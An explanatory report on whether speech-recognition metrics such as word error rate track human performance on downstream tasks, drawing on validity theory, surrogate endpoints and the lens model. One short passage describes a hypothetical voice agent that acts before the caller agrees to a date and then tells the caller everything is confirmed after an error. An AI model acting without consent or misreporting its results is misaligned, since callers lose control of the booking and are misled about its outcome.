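# Validating AI component metrics against human performance on the downstream task

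## Component scores and the tasks they stand for

Most AI systems consist of several parts, and developers usually score each part on its own, using what is called a component metric. A speech recogniser, for example, turns recorded speech into text, and its usual metric is the word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. People usually want the transcript in order to do something else, such as book a flight or find out what a meeting decided. The job for which someone uses a part's output is the downstream task. Two questions apply to any component metric. Should developers have to show that it tracks how well people do the downstream task before they rely on it? And does it measure the information people use in doing that task? Speech recognition offers unusually direct evidence on both, because researchers have had people carry out tasks using only a recogniser's output.

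### From speech to reply

A spoken dialogue system is a program that helps a user do something by talking with them. For example, a caller might tell an airline's system, "I want to go to Boston on Monday."

The recogniser first converts the sound into words. Many recognisers can return an n-best list, which ranks the several most likely transcripts. For example, "I want to go to Austin on Monday" might come first and the correct sentence second. They often also attach a confidence score, which is the recogniser's estimate of how likely a word or sentence is to be correct.

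The next component is language understanding. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) details the classic design, in which the system holds a form with blanks called slots. For air travel, the slots include the city of origin, the destination and the date. The understanding component determines that the caller is talking about flights and wants to find one, and that "Boston" belongs in the destination slot and "Monday" in the date slot. The system keeps a running record of what the caller has supplied so far.

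The system then chooses an action. The simplest rule is to ask questions until every slot has a value and then query the flight database. Better rules also use the confidence score. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds. Below the lowest, the system rejects the utterance and says it did not understand. Above the lowest, it asks the caller to confirm the request. Above the second, it includes the value in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Boston?") so that the caller can object. Above the third, it does not check. The system then composes a reply, and a speech synthesiser speaks it.

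Newer systems often use a large language model for both middle steps. The model reads the transcript and decides what to say and which software tools to call. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test from the voice company Smallest AI, describes most voice agents as chains of this kind. The alternative is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. It doesn't have to transcribe the caller's speech, so there may be no transcript from which to calculate a word error rate.

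### Why developers score the parts separately

Developers use component scores partly because they save money and time. A trial with users needs people, tasks, recordings and someone to judge the results, and Belz pointed out in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (2009) that these costs recur with every new data set and every new group of systems. To measure word error rate, a developer needs a set of recordings transcribed by hand, but can then rescore the recogniser after every change by running a script.

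An automatic score that takes little effort to compute also lets laboratories compare their results. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, criticised the word error rate but still wanted a direct, automatic measure of the recogniser to replace it, because they thought user trials would impede comparison and fragment research. There is some historical support for this view. The US defence research agency ARPA ran roughly annual contests in which laboratories tested their recognisers on the same recordings. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Automatic Speech Recognition* that the contests led laboratories to borrow widely from one another, because everyone could see which ideas had reduced errors the year before.

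A score for a whole call can register a failure without showing the developer whether to repair the recogniser or the language model. Mishra and colleagues imagine a caller who wants to move a delivery. The recogniser garbles one digit of the tracking number. The language model passes the wrong number on, acts before the caller has agreed to a date, gets an error back and tells the caller that everything is confirmed.

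Sparck Jones had already described this trade-off in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994). Testing a language system end to end leaves the fewest doubts about what it can do but provides the least analysis. Testing a component provides the most analysis but risks holding the component to a standard that does not suit its use. She said people might apply word error rate beyond its legitimate uses.

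### Word error rate

To compute the word error rate (WER), a scoring program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a correct one, the reference, and finds the smallest number of edits that separates them. A wrong word in place of a right one is a substitution, a missing word is a deletion and an extra word is an insertion. With *S*, *D* and *I* for the three counts and *N* for the number of words in the reference,

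$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Developers normally standardize both texts first, so that "$100" matches "one hundred dollars" and a stray "um" doesn't count as an error. To score a whole test set, they generally divide the total number of errors by the total number of reference words.

Word error rate (WER) is not a true rate, because it can exceed 100%. Insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator, which is the number of words in the reference. If a caller says only "Boston" and the recogniser returns "was it in", the transcript has one substitution and two insertions against a single reference word, so its WER is 300%. McCowan and colleagues objected that this makes the absolute value hard to interpret.

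A more serious difficulty shows up in quite ordinary sentences. The caller's request, "I want to go to Boston on Monday", has eight words. Here are two faulty transcripts of it, with the number of wrong values in the two slots the caller filled:

| Transcript | Errors | WER | Wrong slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want go to Boston Monday | 3 deletions ("I", "to", "on") | 3/8 = 37.5% | 0 of 2 |
| I want to go to Austin on Monday | 1 substitution ("Austin" for "Boston") | 1/8 = 12.5% | 1 of 2 |

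Any booking clerk could act on the clipped transcript. The fluent one, with a third of the error rate, sends the caller to Texas.

Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, whether or not an error in it changes the meaning. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different metric, gives the example of "depart at fifteen" transcribed as "depart at fifty". In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much such differences matter to a language model that turns spoken requests into software commands. They made one edit at a time to 210 requests, matching the edits so that each raised WER by the same amount. Errors in function words, such as "a" for "the", lowered the share of correct commands by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 21.9 points for errors in numbers, such as "32" for "22", and 25.7 for errors in negations. These losses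 may not be the same size when a person reads the transcript, because a person might spot an implausible number and query it.

Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally agree an error in a word like "Tuesday" should count for more than an error in "of". Nobody has found a weighting that suits every application. One alternative is to report a narrower error rate alongside word error rate (WER). *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), which compares systems that negotiate by phone, reports a separate error rate for sums of money because errors in those words cost money.

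The Boston example shows that WER can misjudge a single sentence, but WER is normally an average over thousands of words. If a recogniser that drops more small words also gets more city names wrong, WER will still rank recognisers correctly. There is a little evidence of this in Wang and colleagues' test of three recognisers on 594 requests. The recognisers had WERs of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1% and got 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% of commands right, respectively, so the ones with lower WERs also did better on the task. Three recognisers are far too few to settle the question, but the result shows why a case against WER needs data on outcomes and not just a collection of mistranscriptions.

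### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Language researchers distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation scores a component on its own, typically by comparing its output with a reference, as WER does. Extrinsic evaluation scores a component by its effect on something outside it, such as how well a person does a task. An example is counting how many callers end up with the right ticket before and after a change of recogniser.

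Some measures fall between intrinsic and extrinsic. Slot error rate, the share of wrong slots in the table above, is closer to the caller's purpose than WER is, but it does not measure whether the caller got a ticket, so Jurafsky and Martin call it "less extrinsic" than task success. An extrinsic evaluation also need not involve people. For example, Wang and colleagues scored transcripts by the commands that software derived from them, which does not show how a human would have managed.

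Extrinsic studies of single components are scarce. In *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues found very few studies published in the previous ten years that had tested the language generation component, which words the system's replies, inside a complete system. They suggest cost as the likely reason.

### Testing the metric itself

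A developer who cannot run an extrinsic evaluation for every new recogniser can check in two ways whether WER is a fair substitute.

An outcome test asks whether human success on the downstream task rises and falls with the metric. Researchers might give people transcripts with different WERs, set them all the same task, and see whether those with the worse transcripts do worse. An information-use test asks which parts of the recogniser's output people rely on. Here researchers might hold WER steady and vary the rest: blank out the small words, say, or add confidence scores, or offer an n-best list in place of a single transcript. (In the vocabulary of measurement theory, an outcome test bears on predictive validity and an information-use test on construct validity.)

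A metric can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose a recogniser gets each of the eight words in the Boston request wrong 20% of the time, independently and with no insertions, and the clerk needs only "Boston" and "Monday". WER is 20%, and the clerk gets both words in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of calls. Halving the error rate on every word lowers WER to 10% and raises the clerk's success rate to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Across a range of recognisers whose errors are spread evenly over the words like this, WER would easily pass an outcome test, although the clerk ignores six of the eight words it counts.

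Suppose instead that the engineer improves only those six words, cutting their error rate to about 6.7%. WER again falls to 10%, but the clerk's success rate stays at 64%.

A metric can therefore pass an outcome test but fail an information-use test, and the failure matters once somebody optimises the metric. Small words are common, so reducing errors in them is a tempting way to lower the word error rate (WER). The earlier correlation was real, but it depended on errors in the ignored words occurring alongside errors in the words that matter for the task.

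Conversely, a metric can do well in an information-use test but have little relation to task success. Suppose a metric counts errors only in cities and dates, the words the clerk relies on. If the clerk can ask "Did you say Austin?" and every caller ends up with the right ticket, success will hardly vary with the metric. The errors might still add a minute to the call, so an outcome test based on completed bookings would show no effect, while one based on time might show a substantial one.

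Information that looks useful may also go unused, or may not help when people do use it. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) analyses recognisers and reports a trial in which users corrected transcripts. Confidence scores correlated with whether words were correct, but the scores of correct and incorrect words overlapped heavily. Highlighting doubtful words did not make users more efficient, and they did not find it helpful. Ordinary WER ignores confidence scores and all but the top entry of the n-best list. Whether that is a defect depends on what people do with this information.

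### What developers might do

Belz's answer is to validate: test the metric against how well users perform, as a one-off experiment, and then go on using it cheaply.

Others would keep word error rate (WER) because it measures transcription well. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), which tests whether recognisers get items such as file paths and commands exactly right, still treats WER as useful for broad transcript quality. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian audio tests, lends this view some support: models with lower WER did better on tasks that depend mainly on the words, such as translation, though the link was much weaker where tone of voice or cultural knowledge mattered. Favre, Cheung and colleagues found in *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems* that WER failed to predict how well people extracted decisions from meeting transcripts, but even they grant that there is probably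 no better score for transcription itself.

The remaining option is to measure the whole system instead of scoring a component and validating that score. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It uses simulated callers to hold complete spoken conversations with a voice agent, then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database. It also checks how well the recogniser transcribed names and codes, but only to diagnose failures, and the main scores exclude this check.

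The choice between these positions depends largely on how well a single validation generalises. Belz's proposal saves money only if a result from one recogniser and one task also holds for others, and Favre and colleagues, who ran such an experiment, list transfer between tasks as a significant unsolved problem. Testing the whole system avoids that problem, but the developer with the garbled tracking number must again guess which part to fix.

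## What measurement theory requires of a score

Belz proposed testing a metric once against user performance and then continuing to use it, but this leaves open what the test has to show. Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with intelligence and personality tests, as did medical statisticians with laboratory measurements that stand in for survival. Both groups developed requirements for such measures. Word error rate (WER) could meet some of them fairly easily, but others are very hard to meet.

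### Prediction and measurement

An employer gives job applicants a test in which they arrange blocks, only to predict how well they will work. Their later performance is the criterion, the outcome the score is meant to predict. If the scores correlate with the criterion, the test has predictive validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used this example to separate prediction from the more ambitious claim that a test measures some property of the people who take it.

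A construct is a property, such as anxiety, that no single observation can settle. An investigator who wants to measure anxiety therefore has no criterion to correlate the score with and has to argue from a theory of what anxious people do. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The investigator can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting them further. But if the investigator says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. The investigator then needs other findings, for example that the scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to the students' career aims. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property people say it measures, and the evidence for it is a pattern of results like these.

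Two of the methods that Cronbach and Meehl recommended also apply to speech recognition. One is to observe people as they take the test. If students fail a mathematics test mostly because they misread the questions, a low score is poor evidence of weak mathematics. An information-use test similarly observes people working with a recogniser's output. The other method is to intervene and measure what changes. Coaching may improve both a pupil's test score and their schoolwork, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Similarly, an engineer may lower WER by fixing small words that the booking clerk ignores, which improves the score without helping the clerk.

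Cronbach and Meehl also warned that the criterion may be no better than the test. They imagined checking a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings and finding that the psychiatrist had called an easy-going patient rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter. A measure can even replace the criterion that first validated it, as thermometers replaced touch. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. But the readings were also more regular than touch, for instance in the melting points they gave for samples of the same material, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands.

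WER has part of what the thermometer had, since two laboratories that use the same reference transcripts and scoring rules will get the same number. To stop needing validation against human performance, as the thermometer stopped needing validation against touch, it would also need regular relations with other things that matter and a theory of why they hold. Even then, a developer who uses WER to predict bookings couldn't discard bookings as a crude early criterion, because a correct ticket is what the caller wanted, whereas touch was only ever a rough guide to temperature.

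### Does validity belong to the test or to its use?

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing treat validity similarly. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. In their example, a score on Mathematical Olympiad problems may be decent evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity.

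Kane treats validation as an argument that leads from a score to a decision, and each step can be challenged. Suppose a developer switches to a new recogniser because its WER on a test set is 10% and the old one's is 12%. The developer is assuming that the new recogniser will also make fewer errors on real calls, that fewer errors will mean more correct bookings, and that the gain will justify the cost of switching. Evidence for one of these assumptions does not support the others. A developer who only wants to know which recogniser makes fewer errors on that test set needs none of these assumptions.

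In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A correlation, however high, is not enough to meet this definition.

By this standard, WER is an excellent measure of transcription error, because its formula guarantees that wrong words raise it. It doesn't measure how useful a transcript is to a booking clerk, even if the two correlate at 0.9, because usefulness does not cause WER. Wrong words affect both, since they raise WER and some of them also ruin bookings.

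The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "valid", since Messick and Kane would also want evidence before anyone treated word error rate (WER) as a measure of usefulness. But the causal account explains why an engineer can lower WER without helping the clerk. Errors in small words raise WER but don't affect the clerk's work.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a strong incentive to use surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that replace the outcome doctors care about, the true endpoint. A trial that waits for patients to die may take ten years and thousands of people, while one that measures their blood pressure may take months. Researchers were often content to show that the surrogate and the true endpoint were well correlated.

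Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, thought this far too weak. He wanted a surrogate to give the right answer about treatments: a test for any difference between treatments on the surrogate should also be a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint. To secure this he proposed a condition, which in simplified notation reads

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

Here *T* is the true endpoint, *S* is the surrogate, *Z* is the treatment the patient received, and *f* is the probability distribution of *T* given the variables to the right of the bar. The condition means that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the true outcome. (Prentice wrote it with the death rate at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to then.) If the condition holds, a treatment can affect survival only through the surrogate, so a treatment that doesn't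 change the surrogate doesn't change survival. Prentice added that the surrogate must carry some information about the true endpoint, because otherwise a treatment could change the surrogate without affecting patients.

The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large heart-disease trial, shows why he was so strict. It produced important differences between its groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, all prominent risk factors for heart disease, but not the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease.

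For speech recognition, let *T* be whether the caller gets the right ticket, *S* the WER of the call's transcript and *Z* the recogniser that produced it. Prentice's condition then requires that, among calls with the same WER, the chance of getting the right ticket does not depend on which recogniser was used.

The two improved recognisers in the Boston example, each with an average WER of 10%, show how this can fail. The first gets every word wrong 10% of the time. The second gets the city and the day, which are all the clerk needs, wrong 20% of the time and each of the six small words about 6.7% of the time. Now look only at calls in which exactly one word came out wrong, so that the transcript's WER is 12.5% whichever recogniser made it. With the first recogniser the error is equally likely to fall on any of the eight words, and it misses both of the words the clerk needs in 6/8 = 75%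 of these calls. With the second, the odds of an error are 1 to 14 on each small word and 1 to 4 on each important one. The chance that the single error is harmless is therefore

$$\frac{6 \times \frac{1}{14}}{6 \times \frac{1}{14} + 2 \times \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{6}{13} \approx 46\%$$

So at the same WER, the clerk books the right ticket 75% of the time with one recogniser and 46% with the other. Yet within each recogniser's calls, transcripts with more errors lead to fewer correct bookings. A researcher who studied only one recogniser would find a clear correlation and might well conclude that WER is valid.

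The condition can also fail through what Prentice described as pathways that bypass the surrogate. A cancer drug may shrink tumours but also poison patients, which tumour size doesn't measure. Similarly, WER doesn't measure whether a recogniser has better confidence scores, which may let the system query the right words, or runs faster, which may keep callers from hanging up.

Narrowing the metric to the words that matter doesn't necessarily help, as Prentice's example of breast cancer screening suggests. Researchers hoped to judge screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis run almost no risk of dying of the disease, but strict enough that women with the diagnosis run the same risk whether or not they were screened. These requirements conflict. A count of errors in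 cities and dates has a similar problem. It misses the error when a caller's "not Monday" loses its "not", but a broader count starts to include harmless errors.

Prentice's definition is less demanding in one respect, because it applies only to the treatments under comparison. He thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By analogy, WER might be a good measure for comparing successive versions of one recogniser, if their errors keep the same pattern, but a bad one for comparing that recogniser with one of a different design. Belz's one-off experiment would then justify using WER for the first comparison but not the second.

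A researcher can check the condition by predicting task success from WER and seeing whether adding the recogniser's identity improves the prediction. If the study is small, finding no improvement is only weak evidence that the condition holds. Molenberghs (2002) noted that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's definition of a surrogate only for binary endpoints, such as dead or alive. WER is not binary, so the criteria are a demanding check but don't guarantee that it meets the definition. Prentice thought that data would usually need support from an account of the mechanism, and was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates.

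### The lens model

Prentice's condition concerns outcomes and does not cover which parts of a transcript the clerk relied on. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model for that kind of question, building on an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, a person has to infer something they cannot observe directly from imperfect signs called cues. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who judges tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall. A clerk who reads a transcript without hearing the caller also has to rely on cues.

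The model relates each cue both to the truth and to the person's judgment. The second relation reflects the weight the person gives the cue. People judge well when they weight each cue by how well it predicts the truth. In a 1955 study by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. Hammond could then compare how the features related to the patients' scores on a standard IQ test with how they related to the psychologists' estimates. The median correlation between estimates and test scores was 0.47.

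Ledyard Tucker put the model into a single equation in 1964. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, state it as

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1 - R_e^2)(1 - R_s^2)}$$

To use it, a researcher fits two linear regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the person's judgments. The symbols are:

- $r_a$, achievement: the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
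- $R_e$, environmental predictability: the correlation between the truth and the first regression's predictions of it, or how much the cues can reveal at best when combined linearly.
- $R_s$, response consistency: the correlation between the judgments and the second regression's predictions of them, or how steadily the person applies a linear rule to the cues.
- $G$, matching: the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, which is high when the person weights the cues as the truth does.
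- $C$: the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It picks up knowledge that is not among the listed cues, and cues that people use in a nonlinear way.

Suppose a clerk rates how likely it is that the city in each transcript is correct. The clerk has two uncorrelated cues, the recogniser's confidence score for the city and how smoothly the rest of the sentence reads. Confidence correlates 0.8 with whether the city is correct, and smoothness correlates 0. But the clerk's ratings correlate 0.48 with confidence and 0.64 with smoothness.

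For uncorrelated cues, the multiple correlation is the square root of the sum of the squared cue correlations. So $R_e = 0.8$ and $R_s = \sqrt{0.48^2 + 0.64^2} = 0.8$. Matching is $G = (0.8 \times 0.48 + 0 \times 0.64)/(0.8 \times 0.8) = 0.6$. If $C$ is zero, achievement is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.38. An equally consistent clerk who ignored smoothness would have $G = 1$ and an achievement of 0.64.

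Suppose the first clerk also knows that the airline has no Monday flight to Austin, a fact that neither cue contains. If this knowledge makes $C$ equal to 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, and achievement rises to about 0.56.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 such tasks in 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79 and consistency at 0.80. Matching was worse where people had more than three cues (0.71 against 0.88), and a transcript with confidence scores and an n-best list offers many more. *C* averaged only 0.05, but it was 0.13 where people had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference to mean that people were using information the researchers had left out of their models. This is likely to happen when people read transcripts too, because readers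 already know a lot about flights, cities and what callers tend to want.

In this model, an information-use test measures how much weight the clerk gives to the words, the confidence scores and the alternatives. It can't show that the clerk uses WER itself, because calculating WER requires a correct transcript, which the clerk doesn't have. The weights also describe only the clerk's habits, which may be mistaken. In the example, the clerk gives the most weight to a worthless cue, and a metric built to copy those weights would include the same mistake.

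Most researchers now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely a study's task resembles real use, and this report does too. Brunswik's followers use it to mean the correlation between a cue and the truth, so in their sense a confidence score could have an ecological validity of 0.8.

### Validity theory and AI benchmarks

AI researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Of the definitions the articles gave for what they were measuring, 47.8% were contested.

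Far fewer articles included anything close to an outcome test. The reviewers found 23 that compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, such as doctors using the model in practice instead of exam questions. In another 119 they judged the benchmark itself realistic, and in 308 they found neither. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also excluded benchmarks that require audio, so it is not evidence about speech recognition.

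Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models alike. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model that reasons badly can pick the stereotyped answer without being biased.

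The study doesn't isolate general ability, which may make all the rankings more similar, and it compares benchmarks only with one another, not with outcomes for users. Still, it is a warning for speech research, where a new transcript score may agree closely with WER only because both compare the same words with the same reference.

Some disagreements about a metric are about what it should measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate defining a concept from building an instrument to measure it, and complain that AI researchers tend to go straight to the instrument. Two engineers may agree on every number and still disagree about WER because one takes "good recognition" to mean getting the right words and the other takes it to mean getting the right booking. Wallach and colleagues also hold that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument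 in a new context. That counts against Belz's one-off experiment, though it leaves open how often a second examination would overturn the first.

Salaudeen and colleagues think critics too often reject a score because it fails to support a broad claim, when it could support a narrower one. The further a claim goes beyond what someone has measured, the more evidence it needs. Claiming that a speech recogniser gets fewer words wrong on similar recordings requires little evidence beyond the word error rate (WER), but claiming that callers will do better with it requires an outcome test.

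### When human performance is the right criterion

Messick, Kane and Prentice all tie validity evidence to a particular use of a score, so a developer who relies on WER for several purposes needs evidence for each. That evidence doesn't always have to come from people doing a task. If a court wants a verbatim record, for example, the system's job is to get the words right. Testing it on a properly drawn sample of court recordings samples that job directly, which establishes what Cronbach and Meehl called content validity. WER then needs no further criterion unless the court cares about some errors more than others.

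When software acts on the transcript, the natural criterion is the software's behavior. Wang, Su and Xiong used this criterion when they counted correct commands. The errors that affect people may differ from those that affect programs, so human performance could mislead a developer about such a system.

Human performance is the right criterion when people read the transcript, or when the claim is about how callers fare. Studying people can also help evaluate a system that will run without them. If a person who has only the recogniser's output can book the right ticket, the output contained enough information to book it, at least for a reader with that person's background knowledge. If a dialogue system fails on the same output, the recogniser isn't the only cause. Human failure is less informative, because the clerk may have had the information but misread it, like the one who trusted smooth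 sentences.

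## How to test whether human performance follows a metric

Suppose an airline's clerks book flights from a speech recogniser's transcripts without hearing the callers. A researcher wants to test the word error rate (WER) with both an outcome test and an information-use test.

### Running an outcome test

The researcher first has to choose a measure of success, and a poor choice can determine the result in advance. If clerks can ask the callers questions, for example, time per call may be a better measure than correct tickets. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers’ Comprehension*, had Chinese students watch English video clips with live transcripts and answer five questions about each. They balanced questions about the gist against questions about details such as numbers and place names, since an error that ruins a detail may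 leave the gist intact.

Next, the researcher needs transcripts with different WERs. Several real recognisers will produce realistic errors, but they may also differ in speed or in their confidence scores. Deleting and replacing words by hand can produce any WER, but the errors may look nothing like a recogniser's. In *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by setting up a recogniser to produce realistic transcripts at whatever WER they chose. Pan and colleagues re-recorded their clips through a distant microphone, which raised WER from 20% to 35%.

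The easiest option is to compare recorded calls that have high word error rates (WERs) with calls that have low ones. But a caller with a complicated trip may speak less clearly and also be harder to book for. WER and failed bookings would then rise together even if the recogniser's errors didn't cause any of the failures.

Each clerk should work at every level of WER, so that a level doesn't look easy just because a good clerk was assigned to it, but should never see the same request twice. A Latin square meets both requirements. The first group of clerks gets batch 1 of the requests with perfect transcripts (0% WER), batch 2 at 10% and batch 3 at 20%. The second group gets the same three batches at 10%, 20% and 0%, and the third group gets them at 20%, 0% and 10%.

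The researcher can then fit a model such as

$$\log\frac{p_{cis}}{1-p_{cis}} = a + b\,\text{WER}_{is} + \text{clerk}_c + \text{request}_i + \text{system}_s$$

where $p_{cis}$ is the chance that clerk *c* books request *i* correctly from system *s*'s transcript. The coefficient *b* is the effect of WER, and it is negative if errors hurt. The last three terms allow for the clerk's skill, the request's difficulty and anything else about the system that affects bookings. (Prentice's condition requires the system term to be zero.)

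Statisticians call this a mixed model. It treats clerks, requests and systems as samples from larger populations, so the conclusions can extend beyond the ones in the study. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that older methods such as analysis of variance can treat only one factor this way, usually the people. A researcher who ignores the variation between requests may report an effect of WER that holds only for the forty requests in the experiment.

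*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 items. Pan and colleagues had 240 answers per condition, from 24 students answering ten questions each. Students did somewhat better with a transcript that had a 20% word error rate than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The 1,600 figure doesn't apply directly to right-or-wrong answers, but recruiting more students still can't make up for a study having only six clips.

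### Two systems with the same score

If WER captured everything about a transcript that matters to the clerks, two recognisers with the same WER would lead to the same number of correct bookings. The researcher can test this by comparing two recognisers that have equal WERs but make very different errors. A reliable difference in correct bookings would be evidence that WER misses something that matters to the clerks.

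Holding WER equal leaves only the difference in city names, which makes this a much sharper test than a correlation across recognisers of varying quality. Across such recognisers, errors in small words and in city names tend to fall together, so the researcher couldn't tell which ones mattered.

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, showed 30 deaf or hard-of-hearing people pairs of captions with identical WERs, so WER could not predict which caption they would prefer. Participants preferred the captions that scored better on a new metric designed for captions. But the study measured preference, and people may prefer a caption without understanding more from it. Favre and colleagues' meeting study includes an equal-WER comparison in which people performed a real task.

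*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a systematic method that image-quality researchers use to find such pairs. In a "maximum differentiation competition", a program starts from a noisy copy of a picture and alters it step by step in two opposite directions to look for two versions that the metric scores about equally, although one is plainly closer to the original.

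A simpler approach is to pick existing cases on which two metrics disagree. *JLD* (2026), which proposes an image metric of the same name, includes a study in which ten people judged 40 such cases. JLD matched the majority in 24 of 28 decisions, and a rival metric, DISTS, in 14 of 26. Choosing cases this way provides a lot of information from only ten people, but the DISTS result doesn't show how well that metric does on ordinary images, where the metrics may seldom disagree.

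If the clerks do equally well with both recognisers, the result is consistent with human performance following WER, but testing another pair with other kinds of errors might still show that it doesn't.

### Finding out which information people use

One technique is to blank out words at random and compare clerks' bookings with and without each word. If they get 90% right when they can see "Boston" and 20% when they can't, the word matters. Psychologists developed this method for pictures and call it "bubbles". *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions* applied it to videos of tennis shots. People watched partly hidden clips and predicted where the ball would go. Seeing the ball's path just after it left the racquet helped them.

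However, hiding information can change what people do. Murray and Gold (2004) found in *Troubles with bubbles* that it drastically changed how people judged simple shapes. If a caller asks for "Monday the 14th", a clerk with the whole transcript may read only "Monday", but will use "the 14th" when "Monday" is hidden, so the experiment makes both look important. The method's inventors, Gosselin and Schyns, had checked their results on faces by showing people only the parts that seemed to matter, and people did about as well as with whole faces. Murray and Gold replied that redundant parts would produce the same result. A clerk who sees only "Monday" and "the 14th" will do as well as one who sees the whole transcript, even if clerks normally read just one of the two.

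Eye tracking can measure which component outputs people look at without changing the display. Loth, Jettka and colleagues (2015) used it in *Ghost-in-the-Machine reveals human social signals for human–robot interaction*. In a Ghost-in-the-Machine study, a person controls a robot and perceives the scene only through its recognisers. Their participants ran a robot bartender from a screen with ten indicators for each customer, such as whether the customer was close to the bar and the speech recogniser's output. In the turns when participants first acknowledged a customer, they spent 21% of the time they looked at that customer's indicators on the one for whether the customer's body faced the bar and 2% on the one for speech, compared with 10% each if they had looked at all ten equally.

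But people can look at something without taking it in. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, although 12 of them had looked straight at it. People can also take in things they never look at directly, as *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* points out. Eye trackers also make mistakes. When Loth's participants served drinks, the indicator for the position of the customer's face got 37% of the looking time for one customer and 17% for the other. The first customer's indicator was right next to the control panel, so the tracker had probably counted some glances at the controls as glances at the indicator.

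A third technique, policy capturing, regresses people's actions on what the screen displayed to estimate the weights they give to cues in the lens model. Loth and colleagues applied it to the decision to acknowledge a customer. Two indicators, closeness to the bar and whether the body faced it, explained people's decisions almost as well as all the indicators together (R² of 0.321 against 0.335). Yet closeness received only 11% of the looking time, which they couldn't distinguish from random gaze, perhaps because a red or green light can be read at a glance.

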